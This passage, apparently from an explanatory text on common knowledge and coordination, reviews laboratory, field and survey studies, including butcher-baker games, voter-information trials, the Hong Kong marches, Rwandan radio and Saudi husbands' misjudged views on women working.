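Free riding could still affect who pays for an announcement, although one person can sometimes provide it alone. Suppose a resident could hire the square for 3, which would raise the chance of a successful demand from zero to 80%. Her expected gain from signing would then be 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, so she would hire the square if nobody else was going to. At a price of 4 she would not, even though the reading would be worth about 3,600 to the 1,000 households together. The engineer may have faced a similar choice, since she could have lost her job for speaking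 in public.

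## Laboratory experiments on private, shared and public information

Hiring the square for a public reading is worth the money only if residents respond as the models assume. This is hard to check in a real town because an announcement in the square usually also informs people who had not heard the news. In a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same fact and vary only what each person learns about who else knows it.

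### The butcher and the baker

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) paired people online as a butcher and a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot-dog buns for a larger profit, but only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher had a similar choice, and hot dogs were worth making only when their price was high. The researchers paid participants according to both players' choices.

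On days when the price was high, the researchers varied how the players learned this. Kyle Thomas, the lead author, gave approximate results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge*. Steven Pinker, a co-author, gave slightly different results in a 2016 talk, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

| Condition | What the baker knows | Tried to cooperate (Thomas) | Tried to cooperate (Pinker) |
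|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The price is high | about 15% | about 10% |
| Shared, one layer | The butcher knows the price too | about 50% | just under 50% |
| Shared, two layers | The butcher also knows that she knows it | about 50% | just under 50% |
| Common | A loudspeaker told them both | about 85% | about 90% |

Thomas added that the rate under private knowledge stayed near 15% when the researchers changed the payoffs or the number of people involved.

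Suppose rolls earn the baker £10, and buns earn her £15 if the butcher cooperates and nothing if he doesn't. She should make buns only if she thinks the chance that he will cooperate is at least two-thirds. After a loudspeaker announcement, about 85% of butchers cooperate, so buns earn her £12.75 on average, which is more than she would earn from rolls.

The half who tried to cooperate under shared knowledge were probably making a mistake. In the one-layer condition, the butcher has only private knowledge: he knows the price but not that the baker knows it. If butchers behave like bakers, only about 15% of them would make hot dogs, and buns would earn £2.25 on average. Cooperating would make sense only if working together paid more than six times as much as working alone. In the two-layer condition, the butcher is in the same position as a baker with one layer, so he would cooperate about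 half the time. Buns would then earn £7.50 on average, which is still less than rolls. Participants recognised that a loudspeaker was better than a messenger, but many still relied on the messenger.

### What people infer from a public event

Thomas and colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that lets them coordinate. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) points out that such experiments can't establish how publicity leads people to coordinate. Corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without any beliefs about other corals, and a loudspeaker announcement might likewise trigger cooperation directly.

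An earlier experiment by Pinker and James Lee came closer to testing what people believe. Participants read about Michael, who makes a sexual overture to his colleague Lisa while driving her home. If he hinted, participants became less certain with each further layer of belief about the other's beliefs, such as what Michael thought Lisa thought, but if he asked outright, they remained certain at every layer.

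De Freitas and colleagues tested the same inference for events that two people witness. In their first study, 60 people each read three short stories. In one, a car crashes in front of Edward and his neighbour Sally while they water their garden together. In another version, Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that she knows. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward was having various thoughts, from "A car crash just happened" to one with six layers of knowledge about knowledge.

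When the event was public, their average certainty was 88 out of 100 for the crash itself, 76 for two layers, 74 for four and 73 for six. Without a public event, they were much less certain of the deeper layers.

Participants then considered a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and chose which of three commentators they agreed with. The first thought that Edward and Sally both knew such things however long the sentence became, the second thought they did not, and the third thought there was no way to tell. After a public event, 63% agreed with the first commentator. When Sally knew that Edward had seen the crash but Edward did not know that she had, 23% still agreed with the first commentator, although nothing in the story justified that answer.

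In the second study, 57 people saw cartoons of two security guards in a library where a student spills coffee. This time 90% accepted the 18-layer claim when the guards saw the spill in each other's presence, and 18% still accepted it when bookshelves hid the guards from each other. In the hidden case, participants also rated layered beliefs that the guards had no reason to hold at 30 to 36 out of 100 on average. While designing the study, De Freitas and Pinker made the same kind of mistake by crediting a character with one layer too many, which Huang spotted.

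These results support Pinker's suggestion that people sense that something is public and work out a few layers of belief when they need them. They are also a reasonable but incomplete answer to the coral objection. The participants who judged what fictional characters knew had no decision of their own to coordinate, while the butchers and bakers made decisions but did not report layered beliefs. The samples were small, and De Freitas and colleagues found a lot of variation between participants that the distinction between public and non-public events did not explain.

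### Acting on a few layers

People who overestimate what they know about one another may act together when strict reasoning would rule it out. Suppose Ruth and Omar draw two consecutive numbers between 1 and 10, and each sees only their own. If both numbers are below 10, they gain by both choosing A. If either number is 10, or if only one of them chooses A, anyone who chose A loses heavily. Choosing B is safe. A player with 10 chooses B. A player with 9 thinks the other may well have 10, so she chooses B too. A player with 8 must then worry that the other has 9 and will choose B, and the same reasoning rules out A for every number down to 1. If Ruth has a 5, she knows that both numbers are below 10, knows that Omar knows it, and can add two more layers of "knows that the other knows", but it is still not common knowledge.

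In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) ran three experiments with 802 people on a two-person game that raises the same difficulty. Players treated a few layers of shared knowledge as common knowledge, despite the penalties for mistakes. Harvey Lederman's general, who won't attack even after 17 messages, would be unusual among them. Treating shared knowledge this way hurts a player who holds a 9, but two players with low numbers do better than two perfect reasoners would, because both stop considering further layers early.

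Advice can work in a similar way. In a two-player weak-link game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. Both earn more when the lower number is high, but a player who picks a higher number than her partner earns less than if she had matched it. Both do best if they choose 7, but whenever their numbers match, neither gains by changing hers alone. In *You better play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2013), people played 13 rounds with changing partners. After the first few rounds, some groups received a suggestion to pick 7. In one version, everyone saw the suggestion on their screen but didn't learn that the others could see it too.

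Even this private-looking advice led more people to choose 7 than no advice did. Devetag and colleagues were surprised that players who also knew their partners had seen the advice sometimes coordinated more often than players for whom it was common knowledge. This result doesn't fit a simple rule that each further layer of knowledge helps. The players already knew that 7 was best for both of them, so a hint about which number to pick may have been enough. A baker with private knowledge has a harder problem, because her butcher may not know there is anything to gain.

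Learning more about each other can even discourage people from cooperating. *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game* describes an experiment in which a questionnaire was used to label each participant a high or low truster. Participants then chose between a safe option and a joint one that paid more if both took it. In some pairs each player knew only the other's label, and in others both players knew both labels. Low trusters who knew they were facing a high truster cooperated 54% of the time when they did not know their own label, and 37% when they did. A likely reason is that a player who knows her partner has been told she is distrustful expects him to be wary of her. However, there were only 54 low trusters, so the difference amounts to about nine people.

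### When others do not reason as far

In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. It is a numerical version of Keynes's newspaper competition. The average can't be above 100, so nobody should pick above 67. If everyone realises this, the average can't be above 67, so nobody should pick above 44. The next limit is 30, and the argument continues down to 0, which is the only equilibrium.

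The economist Rosemarie Nagel published an experiment on this game in 1995, with groups of 15 to 18 people. When the target was two-thirds of the average, the first-round average was about 37, so the winning number was around 25 and a player who chose the equilibrium number would have lost by a wide margin. When the target was half the average, the first-round average was about 27 and the winning number was around 14. Many choices were consistent with reasoning one or two steps from a starting point of 50, which gives 33 and then 22 in the two-thirds game.

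The player who picks 0 reasons correctly but misjudges the other players. She would lose even if she had explained the argument to each of them separately and each had followed it but doubted that the rest would. As Nagel's groups played more rounds and saw the results, their numbers fell towards 0, so 0 came closer to the winning number.

The game supports the claim that well-informed people suffer from other people's errors. But somebody always wins its one prize, so the group as a whole loses nothing when the average is 37 instead of 0. Although the rules are common knowledge, players have no reliable way to predict one another's reasoning, and publicly announcing the rules can't give them one.

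### Public and private information in an attack game

Nagel also helped to test the theory of global games. In that theory, several outcomes are possible under common knowledge, but only one remains when people have slightly noisy private estimates. The test addressed a concern that public information might destabilise markets by letting attacks on a currency succeed or fail on expectations alone. In *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001) reproduced this situation in the laboratory. Participants chose between a safe payment and an attack that paid only if enough others joined. In some sessions everyone saw the true state, and in others each person saw only a private estimate of it.

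In the crowd described earlier, where joining costs 0.6, the theory predicts that people with private estimates will join when the difficulty is at most 0.4. They would do best if they all joined at any difficulty up to 1.

Participants in both kinds of session followed simple cut-off rules, joining the attack when conditions were favourable enough. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), reports only small differences between the two. With public information, participants joined more readily than the global-game solution predicts, which corresponds to a cut-off somewhere above 0.4 in the example. With private information, their cut-offs were closer to that solution. The point at which a group switched from staying out to attacking was about as predictable with public information as with private information. Public information made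 attacks somewhat more common, which is good for speculators and bad for a central bank defending its currency.

Changing the payoffs also moved the cut-offs in the direction that the global-game solution predicts, even though the theory strictly applies only to private information. This suggests that the gap was small because common knowledge of the state does not tell a participant how many others will attack, so she has to guess. If she crudely assumes that every share of attackers is equally likely, her cut-off will be near 0.4 with either kind of information.

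Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, later compared the rule with the theory by giving players different payoffs, which makes the two predict different choices. The rule predicted individual choices better. People therefore seem to arrive at the theory's answer in simple games without following its long chain of reasoning.

These small differences are compatible with the jump from 15% to 85% among butchers and bakers, because "private" means different things in the two experiments. A baker with private knowledge has no reason to think that her butcher has heard about the price. A speculator with private information, however, knows that everyone else has a good estimate too, and all the players know how the experimenters produce the estimates. She already has most of what a public announcement would tell her about the others. We can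 therefore learn little from the attack game about the silent town, where each resident thinks that she alone received a letter. The game is a better guide to a town in which everyone knows that everyone has tested their own tap.

### How far people follow a public signal

The economists Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann tested how people weigh a public signal against a private one, which neither kind of session described above let participants do. They used a version of Morris and Shin's game, in which players try to choose a number close to both an unknown value and the other players' numbers. Each player saw a private signal and a public signal of equal precision.

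If players give a weight of 75% to matching one another, the equilibrium weight on the public signal is 80%, although its accuracy alone would justify only 50%. A player who assumes that the others weight their two signals equally would give the public one 69%. Cornand and Heinemann found that people relied more on the public signal than on the private one, but less than the equilibrium predicts, and roughly as much as this two-step reasoning implies.

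This weakens Morris and Shin's warning that public information can do harm. In the earlier example, the traders' private estimates were eight times as precise as the public one, and publication increased their average squared error by a third. With two-step reasoning, the traders would give the public estimate a weight of about 19%, and publication would reduce that error by 6%. In this example, traders who think less about one another choose numbers that are closer to the truth but further apart.

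### Larger groups and disputed facts

Most of these experiments involved pairs or small groups. *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game* reports two larger studies, with a total of 4,111 participants, of a game in which a group receives a benefit only if its members contribute enough. Participants were more likely to contribute when the required amount was common knowledge than when they knew it only privately. They also expected more of the others to contribute, and were more certain that they would. A statistical analysis suggests that these beliefs explain part of the effect, but this is less certain than the effect itself because the researchers controlled the information participants received, not their beliefs. Common knowledge increased contributions even though each member could hope that others would contribute instead, so it can help groups provide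 some collective goods, at least when contributions must reach a threshold.

Researchers control who hears what in these experiments, so the results are good evidence that information about other people's knowledge can change behaviour even when the facts and payoffs stay the same. But the experiments also remove most of what makes common knowledge hard to create in a town. Participants know what each outcome pays, and they have little reason to doubt the loudspeaker or to suspect that their partners doubt it.

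Suppose only 60% of butchers believe the loudspeaker, and a baker can't tell which ones do. Even if believers cooperate 85% of the time, as in the experiment, the chance that her butcher makes hot dogs is 51%. With rolls at £10 and buns at £15, she should make rolls even though she believes the announcement. Buns would be worth making only if at least 78% of butchers believed it and expected as large a share of bakers to believe it.

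## Field experiments that vary who knows that others know

Field experiments can show whether publicity still matters outside the laboratory, among neighbours who distrust some announcements and must live with the consequences of their actions. In an ideal trial, researchers would send the same message to the same number of people, equally often, in each of two towns, but let only one town know how widely it had been sent.

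Publicity usually changes more than whether people know that others know. When the mayor reads the engineer's letter in the square, residents hear the news a second time, see who else has come, and talk it over on the way home. Repetition might persuade a doubter, a neighbour's argument might change her mind, or fear of gossip might push her to sign. Any of these could produce more signatures even if nobody considered who else knew about the water.

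### One radio drama, heard alone or together

*How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (Arias, 2019) compared private and public delivery of a 57-minute soap opera in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in southern Mexico. The drama follows a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. Hills keep the village loudspeaker from reaching part of the community. There, staff gave randomly selected households the drama on a CD and hinted that nobody else was getting it. In the rest of the village, the loudspeaker broadcast the drama to everyone, and randomly selected households were also invited to listen together in a cafeteria.

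Over the next few days, Arias surveyed 340 people. Those in households invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely than those in CD households to sign a petition for a women's support group, and 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if they heard a neighbour beating his wife. The largest difference was in how strongly people thought their community disapproved of violence, which the invited group rated 0.65 standard deviations higher.

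Arias also combined six measures into one index and compared each group with households beyond the loudspeaker's reach that had received nothing. The invited households scored 0.35 standard deviations higher. Those that could hear the loudspeaker but had no invitation scored 0.19 higher, and the CD households 0.12 lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. The CD group had only 59 people, so the CD's true effect could lie between about −0.5 and +0.2. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the public version did more than the CD, but it can't show that the CD did nothing.

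Higher-order beliefs are a plausible explanation. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, but even those who stayed at home learned from the invitation that others had been asked to listen. CD listeners also heard the script's claim that citizens of Quialana thought beating women was wrong, but hearing it in private seems to have done little to convince them that their neighbours agreed.

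Discussion could also explain some of the difference. Nobody was allowed to talk during the cafeteria broadcast, but people could talk afterwards, and Arias says the design cannot separate the effect of this talk from that of knowing for certain that others had listened too. The loudspeaker on its own raised perceived disapproval by 0.43 standard deviations but hardly affected petition signing. The comparison between the two parts of the village also has a weakness, because hills rather than random assignment determined who lived within range. The households looked similar on the characteristics Arias could check.

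One unwelcome effect of publicity was that people invited to the cafeteria were more pessimistic than CD listeners about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggests that the broadcast may have shown them how common violence already was, or led them to expect a backlash from men.

### Telling voters that others have the message

*Coordinating Voters against Criminal Politicians* (George, Gupta and Neggers, 2018) reports a trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh that varied whether recipients of a message were told that many others had received it, while keeping the message's reach the same. Before the 2017 state election, phone companies sent voice and text messages listing the criminal charges against each main candidate. In about 430 villages, subscribers received only this information. In a similar number, the message added that many people in the area had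 already received it and that the recipient could now join them in electing the right candidate.

Candidates facing charges of murder or attempted murder lost about 0.8 percentage points of the vote where people received the basic message, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Where people received a longer message that mentioned other recipients, these candidates lost about 2.5 points. Candidates with no charges gained about 0.6 points from the longer message and nothing from the basic one, a statistically significant difference.

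Higher-order beliefs seem to explain these results, since neither repetition nor the number of people informed can account for the gap. But the longer message also urged people to act together, and that appeal might win votes by itself. People who got the basic message may also have learned from neighbours that it had gone to the whole village, which would make the two versions more alike.

George, Neggers and Gupta (2026) are more cautious in *Learning, Salience, and Voting*, a rewritten account of the trial, where they say they cannot use it to separate mechanisms. They pool all the messages about criminal charges and estimate that candidates without charges received 3.4% more votes and those with charges 2.7% fewer. They now attribute these changes to both learning and salience, because the messages corrected voters' beliefs and also made them think more about crime when choosing a candidate.

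In a second trial, with 3,700 voters in the 2022 election, the researchers assigned messages to individuals instead of whole villages, so a recipient's neighbours had often received nothing. Recipients were 13 percentage points more likely to know about a candidate's criminal charges, and two points more likely to say they had voted for a candidate without any. Some of the messages again mentioned other recipients, but the overall result suggests that even scattered private information can change a few votes. This result relies on voters' own reports, whereas the 2017 trial used official counts.

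### Reaching one voter in five or four in five

Another way to vary publicity is to change how much of the electorate receives a message. Before Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues worked with a non-partisan organisation that used Facebook advertisements to publicise the results of official spending audits (*Mass Political Information on Social Media*, 2024). They randomly assigned 128 municipalities to receive no advertisements, advertisements aimed at 20% of adults, or advertisements aimed at 80%. They also randomly chose which areas to target within each municipality.

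The advertisements raised the vote share of mayors' parties where the auditors had found little or no misuse of money. The gains below are relative to similar municipalities without advertisements, where incumbents averaged 28% of the vote.

| Area | Advertisements aimed at 20% of adults | Advertisements aimed at 80% of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 2.2 points | 7.9 points |
| Not targeted | 0.9 points | 7.8 points |

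Neither gain in the 20% column was statistically significant. In the 80% municipalities, voters in areas the campaign skipped shifted almost as much as voters in areas it targeted. Living in a municipality where most people could see the advertisements mattered much more than living in a targeted area.

Direct persuasion cannot account for changes this large. In the 80% municipalities, only about 14% of targeted adults watched at least three seconds of the video. Enríquez and colleagues calculate that if only viewers had changed their votes, the advertisements would have had to persuade at least a third of them, a far higher share than earlier studies of persuasion have found. They found little sign that politicians or newspapers had taken up the story, so conversation between voters is the most likely explanation.

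Conversation, however, can spread a fact without creating common knowledge of it. A woman who hears about the audit from her sister may vote differently simply because she now knows about it. To test for coordination more directly, the researchers added a slide to some of the videos telling viewers what share of the municipality's Facebook users could see the advertisement. The slide made no significant difference, but this was a weak test because it appeared near the end and only about 5% to 8% of targeted adults watched the whole video.

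Votes did become more concentrated. The effective number of parties, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares, measures this. Four equal parties count as four, while one party with 70% and three with 10% each count as about 1.9. In the 80% municipalities with clean audits, the number fell by 0.3 to 0.4, or roughly a tenth. Since the incumbents were not especially popular, winning over individual voters would have tended to raise the number, so the fall hints that voters were gathering behind the leading parties. The estimates are less certain than the campaign's size suggests, because each combination of audit result and advertising level contains only about 20 municipalities.

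The gains for clean incumbents were also larger in municipalities where more people were Facebook friends with one another. But in *Information Provision, Voter Coordination, and Electoral Accountability*, Arias, Balán and colleagues describe voters in well-connected Mexican communities using news about misspent money to coordinate on challengers, even when the incumbent turned out to be less corrupt than they had expected. Both patterns make sense if networks help voters settle on a common choice, but a theory that explains both needs to predict in advance whether incumbents or challengers will gain.

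Trials in Mali and Benin suggest that how widely information is shared can matter even when it is delivered by ordinary means. In *Does raising voter expectations improve accountability?*, Gottlieb (2012) reports an experiment across 95 localities in Mali, where some voters were given a civics course on what their local government could and should do for them. In a policy brief, Fearon and Gottlieb (2012) say that the course seemed to work better in communes where most of the villages took part, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

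*Why women participate less in civic activity* (Gottlieb, 2014) found that the course also increased civic activity among men and reduced it among women. Taking part in public life had become more noticeable, which exposed women to more social disapproval in a place where many people objected to their participation. This could discourage a woman even if everybody understood the lesson and knew that everybody else did. Confusing social pressure with common knowledge is therefore a problem, because social pressure may discourage the action that publicity was supposed to encourage.

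In Benin, Claire Adida and colleagues gave voters information about how well their legislators had performed. According to *When Does Information Influence Voters?* (2020), voters rewarded good performance only if the campaign both explained why it mattered to them and spread the information widely in the electoral district. Otherwise, good news reduced the vote for the legislator's party. EGAP's *Can Common Knowledge Improve Common Goods?*, which set out the design, had also predicted that public delivery would work better than private delivery because people would expect others to vote on performance too.

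The campaign in Benin was small compared with the Facebook trial. Enríquez and colleagues put its reach at 4.5% even in the communes where it was most intense, and they interpret its results as showing that wider spread strengthened the civics message but not the accompanying performance information. A voter who knew the true reach would have had little reason to expect most of the district to vote differently. Either people greatly overestimated how many others were informed, or the news spread well beyond the people the campaign reached.

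### Why many information campaigns change little

The largest coordinated test of voter information found that neither good nor bad news about a politician had a detectable average effect on votes. For this test, the first round of a programme called Metaketa, research teams planned seven trials in six countries and agreed beforehand how to pool the results. Each trial was to give voters non-partisan information about politicians. Six trials went ahead, including those in Benin and Mexico, and Thad Dunning and colleagues reported the pooled results in 2019.

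This is roughly what we would expect if voters need to know that others are informed, because most participants received the information individually or in small groups, and few people in each constituency received it at all. Enríquez and colleagues compare earlier studies and find that campaigns reaching a large part of the electorate tend to have larger effects. In *Persuading Voters to Punish Corrupt Vote Buyers*, Schechter and Vasudevan found that a radio campaign during India's 2014 election reduced the vote share of the parties that bought the most votes. But broadcasts also differ from leaflets in how often people receive the message and how much they trust its source, and the studies took place in different countries, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of publicity.

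The Metaketa trial in Mexico is more informative because it varied publicity within one campaign. Before the 2015 municipal elections, Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2018, *Does the Content and Mode of Delivery of Information Matter*) gave voters leaflets about audits and, in some places, also announced the leaflets by loudspeaker. The announcements did not significantly change the leaflets' effect. This is evidence against private delivery as a complete explanation, though voters who hear a loudspeaker in their neighbourhood are still unsure what people in the rest of the municipality have heard.

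A simpler explanation is that the information often did not change people's private beliefs. Dunning and colleagues found little sign that it altered voters' views of politicians' honesty or effort. Voters may have known the facts already, distrusted the source or thought the subject unimportant. Publicity cannot help people coordinate on a conclusion that few of them have drawn. In the 2022 Indian trial, by contrast, private messages did correct beliefs and seem to have changed a small number of votes.

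The trials suggest that voter information usually has a small effect when it is new and relevant, and sometimes a larger one when it reaches most of an electorate. Private delivery probably contributed to the null result, but the evidence does not support treating it as the main cause.

### When other people's turnout makes one's own less necessary

Telling people about others' plans to take part can also reduce turnout. Suppose a march attended by *n* people has a probability of *n*/(*n* + 100) of achieving its aim, and a resident who values success at £1,000 must pay a £2 bus fare to attend. If 100 others are going, her presence raises the chance of success by about 0.25 percentage points, which is worth £2.49 to her, so she goes. If 300 others are going, it raises the chance by only 0.06 points, which is worth 62p, so she stays at home.

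Economists call actions like these strategic substitutes, because each person's action becomes less worthwhile as more people act. Signing in the silent town was a strategic complement, because it became more attractive as more neighbours signed. A real protest can involve both, since marchers may need company for safety when the crowd is small and feel unnecessary when it is large.

Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang tested this in Hong Kong before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. They asked more than a thousand university students whether they planned to go and how many others they expected to go, and paid them for accurate guesses. The day before the march, the researchers told a random selection of the students how many of those surveyed had said they planned to go. Afterwards they asked the students whether they had gone.

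Students who had underestimated how many others planned to march raised their expectations of the turnout and became less likely to march themselves, while those who had overestimated it became more likely to march. Most models of protest as a coordination game predict the opposite. The students were deciding whether to join a real march, and many of them supported its cause.

The experiment did not create common knowledge, because each student learned the figure separately. But it did change students' expectations of how many other people would act, which publicity is also supposed to change. If everyone had received the figure in public, each student could also have guessed that some of the others would now stay at home, which would have made her own attendance a little more useful. Publicity might therefore have weakened the effect, but it would not have turned the march into a coordination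 game.

Hong Kong's July march was also a regular, lawful event at the time, so students did not need a large crowd to protect them from arrest. The result applies less directly to a first protest against a violent government. Friends' turnout may also affect students differently from strangers' turnout. In a later experiment, Leonardo Bursztyn and the same four researchers paid students to attend the 2017 march. Those students were more likely to march again in 2018, but only if the researchers had also paid enough people in their social circle. Marching together may have built friendships and habits, which would explain this result without assuming that a larger crowd is more likely to win.

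### Radio and violence in Rwanda

During the 1994 genocide, the Rwandan radio station RTLM encouraged its listeners to attack the Tutsi minority. No one could run an experiment on such broadcasts, but hills gave some villages better reception than others, and these differences had little to do with local politics. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared these villages, using later prosecutions to measure participation in the killing. He attributed about 10% of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts.

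Like the Facebook campaign, the broadcasts also affected people who didn't receive them. He found that better reception in one village increased militia violence in the villages around it, and that these indirect effects added up to more militia violence than the direct ones. People who couldn't hear the station may have joined because armed groups came from places with reception, or because they saw others taking part.

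Other researchers dispute how much the radio mattered. The political scientist Scott Straus argued in 2007 that the timing and location of the violence did not match the broadcasts well, and that the perpetrators he interviewed mostly described local officials and neighbours recruiting them in person. Gordon Danning later objected that predicted reception is a poor guide to who was listening. Straus's interviews are compatible with the radio having caused 10% of the violence, since most of it would still have had other causes, but Danning's objection would undermine the estimate itself.

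Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that common knowledge caused the violence. The station spread hatred, gave listeners targets, and made clear that the authorities would not protect Tutsi. A listener who learned that he would go unpunished could have acted on that alone. Knowing that his neighbours had heard the same thing and would not stand in his way would have given him a further reason. Comparing villages by their radio reception cannot separate these influences, because reception brought them all at once.

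In a 2009 trial, Elizabeth Levy Paluck used Rwandan radio for the opposite purpose. Some communities listened to a drama about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation drama changed what listeners thought people around them considered proper, and some of their behaviour, but had little effect on their personal beliefs. Both sets of communities listened in groups, so the difference came from the content of the drama. The trial therefore does not show whether people listening alone would have changed their minds about their neighbours.

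## Surveys and historical cases of misjudged public opinion

The reconciliation drama on Rwandan radio changed what listeners thought their neighbours considered proper. Such a change makes people's beliefs more accurate only if they had misjudged their neighbours beforehand, as people often do. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most members think. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) mentions an example from 1968, when most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

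Researchers can look for pluralistic ignorance with two questions. They ask each person whether she supports something, and then how many out of 100 other people she thinks support it. If 80% say yes and the average guess is 50%, people underestimate support by 30 points. The researchers judge the guesses against the answers to the first question, so the method depends on people answering honestly about themselves.

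### Willingness to pay for climate action

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. About 69% said yes. Respondents were also asked how many out of 100 other people in their country would be willing, and their average guess was 43. The average guess was below the actual share in every country, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one.

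People who expected more of the population to pay were more willing to pay themselves. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance that she said she would pay. If expectations caused willingness, closing the 26-point gap would persuade about another 12% of people. But people who would pay may assume that others are like them.

*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviews 81 papers that measured 434 beliefs about other people, on subjects from tax evasion to vaccination. It counts an answer as correct if it was within half a standard deviation of the truth. By that standard, correct answers were in the majority for only a fifth of the beliefs. Seventeen of the papers also recorded respondents' own views or behaviour. In most of these, people tended to think that members of their own group shared their views and that outsiders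 held the opposite ones.

For almost half of the beliefs, at least two and a half times as many people erred on one side as on the other, so their errors would not cancel out in a crowd. People were more accurate about their own group than about outsiders. Bursztyn and Yang warn that researchers may be more likely to publish results on subjects where people turn out to be wrong, which would make misjudgement look more common than it is.

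### What Saudi husbands thought of one another

Bursztyn and colleagues tested what happens when somebody corrects errors like those in Bursztyn and Yang's figures. They ran the experiment in Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands usually had the final say. In October 2017, they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew half of the others in the room. The men answered anonymously on their phones, sitting so that nobody could read a neighbour's screen.

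Across the sessions, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, they guessed that 63% of the others in their session would agree, even though the closest guess earned a $20 gift card. Almost three-quarters guessed too low.

Fear of disapproval can keep an error like this going. A man who thinks his friends would object keeps his opinion to himself, his friends do the same, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that he is in the minority. In a later survey, men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged other men's opinions only slightly, while those who rarely discussed it misjudged them by much more. This result fits the explanation, although men with tolerant friends may also find the subject easier to raise.

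The researchers then showed a random half of the men a chart of the answers given in their own session. Afterwards, each man chose between a $5 gift card and registering his wife with a service that matches Saudi women with employers. About 23% of those who had not seen the chart registered their wives, compared with 32% of those who had. Among men who had not overestimated the others' support, the chart raised registrations from 21% to 34%. It made no clear difference among men who had overestimated it, but the two groups were too small to establish that the chart affected them differently.

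Three to five months later, a survey company telephoned the men again. The researchers could match 381 of them to their earlier answers.

| What the husband reported about his wife | He saw no chart (190 men) | He saw the chart (191 men) |
|---|---|---|
| She had applied for a job outside the home | 11 (5.8%) | 31 (16.2%) |
| She had had an interview for one | 2 (1.1%) | 11 (5.8%) |
| She was working outside the home | 14 (7.4%) | 18 (9.4%) |

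The differences in applications and interviews are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in employment could easily be. The husbands reported these outcomes themselves, and a man who had learned that his neighbours approved of working wives might have been more willing to mention an application.

A second experiment avoids that problem by using an employer's records. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told a random group of the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. In that group, 33% chose the malls and about 26% turned up for the work, compared with 18% and 15% of the other women.

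Each husband saw the chart on his own phone, so he learned what the other men thought but not whether they had learned it too. That would not have been enough in the silent town, but it was enough for some husbands, probably because a man can register his wife whether or not anyone else does, as long as he doesn't expect his neighbours to shun him. But a neighbour who privately approves may still criticise him if he thinks everyone else expects it. Showing the chart to the whole room at once might have removed that worry too, but the experiment did not test this.

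The chart still had a limited effect on beliefs months later. Men who had seen it guessed that 57% of people in their neighbourhood would agree that women should be allowed to work outside the home, while the others guessed 44%. Both figures are well below the 87% found in the sessions. The men may have forgotten the chart, or thought the people in the hotel were unusually liberal.

### When beliefs change more than behaviour

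The Saudi result is one of the more encouraging ones. In about 40% of the studies Bursztyn and Yang could compare, information moved people's guesses at least halfway towards the truth, but behaviour often changed much less. To compare trials, they calculate a persuasion rate by dividing the increase in the share of people who act by the share who would not have acted without the information. For registrations in Riyadh, this is 8.5 percentage points divided by 76.5%, or about 11%.

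Only about a third of the trials had a rate above 10%, and nearly all of those measured behaviour immediately after giving people the information. When researchers waited, the effect was often close to zero. In a trial that gave Italian voters information about politicians, the rate after more than a week was 0.4%. Job applications in Saudi Arabia were an exception, with a rate of about 11% after several months, but the rate for employment was 2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

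The trials with delayed measurements were more often about politics, so the comparison doesn't prove that effects fade, but it does show that a corrected belief is weak evidence of changed behaviour. People may forget the correction or replace one error with another. Bursztyn and Yang give the example of someone hostile to immigrants who learns that they commit fewer crimes than she thought, and then justifies her hostility with the false belief that they steal jobs.

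A correction can also be too small to change what someone does. A resident of the silent town who raised her estimate of the petition's chances from 30% to 60% would still not sign, because she needs the chances to be at least two-thirds. A correction can also reduce participation, as it did among the Hong Kong students who had underestimated how many others planned to march.

### Unsure guesses and cheap answers

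Some of the measured misjudgement may only reflect uncertainty, because people who are unsure of a percentage tend to give an answer near 50%. Suppose each Saudi husband had an accurate impression of his session but trusted it so little that he gave it a weight of 35% and gave the rest to 50%. The average guess would then be 0.35 × 87 + 0.65 × 50, or 63%, which is what the men guessed. They could have guessed this without any of them thinking that the others were conservative. The more confident men did guess more accurately, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

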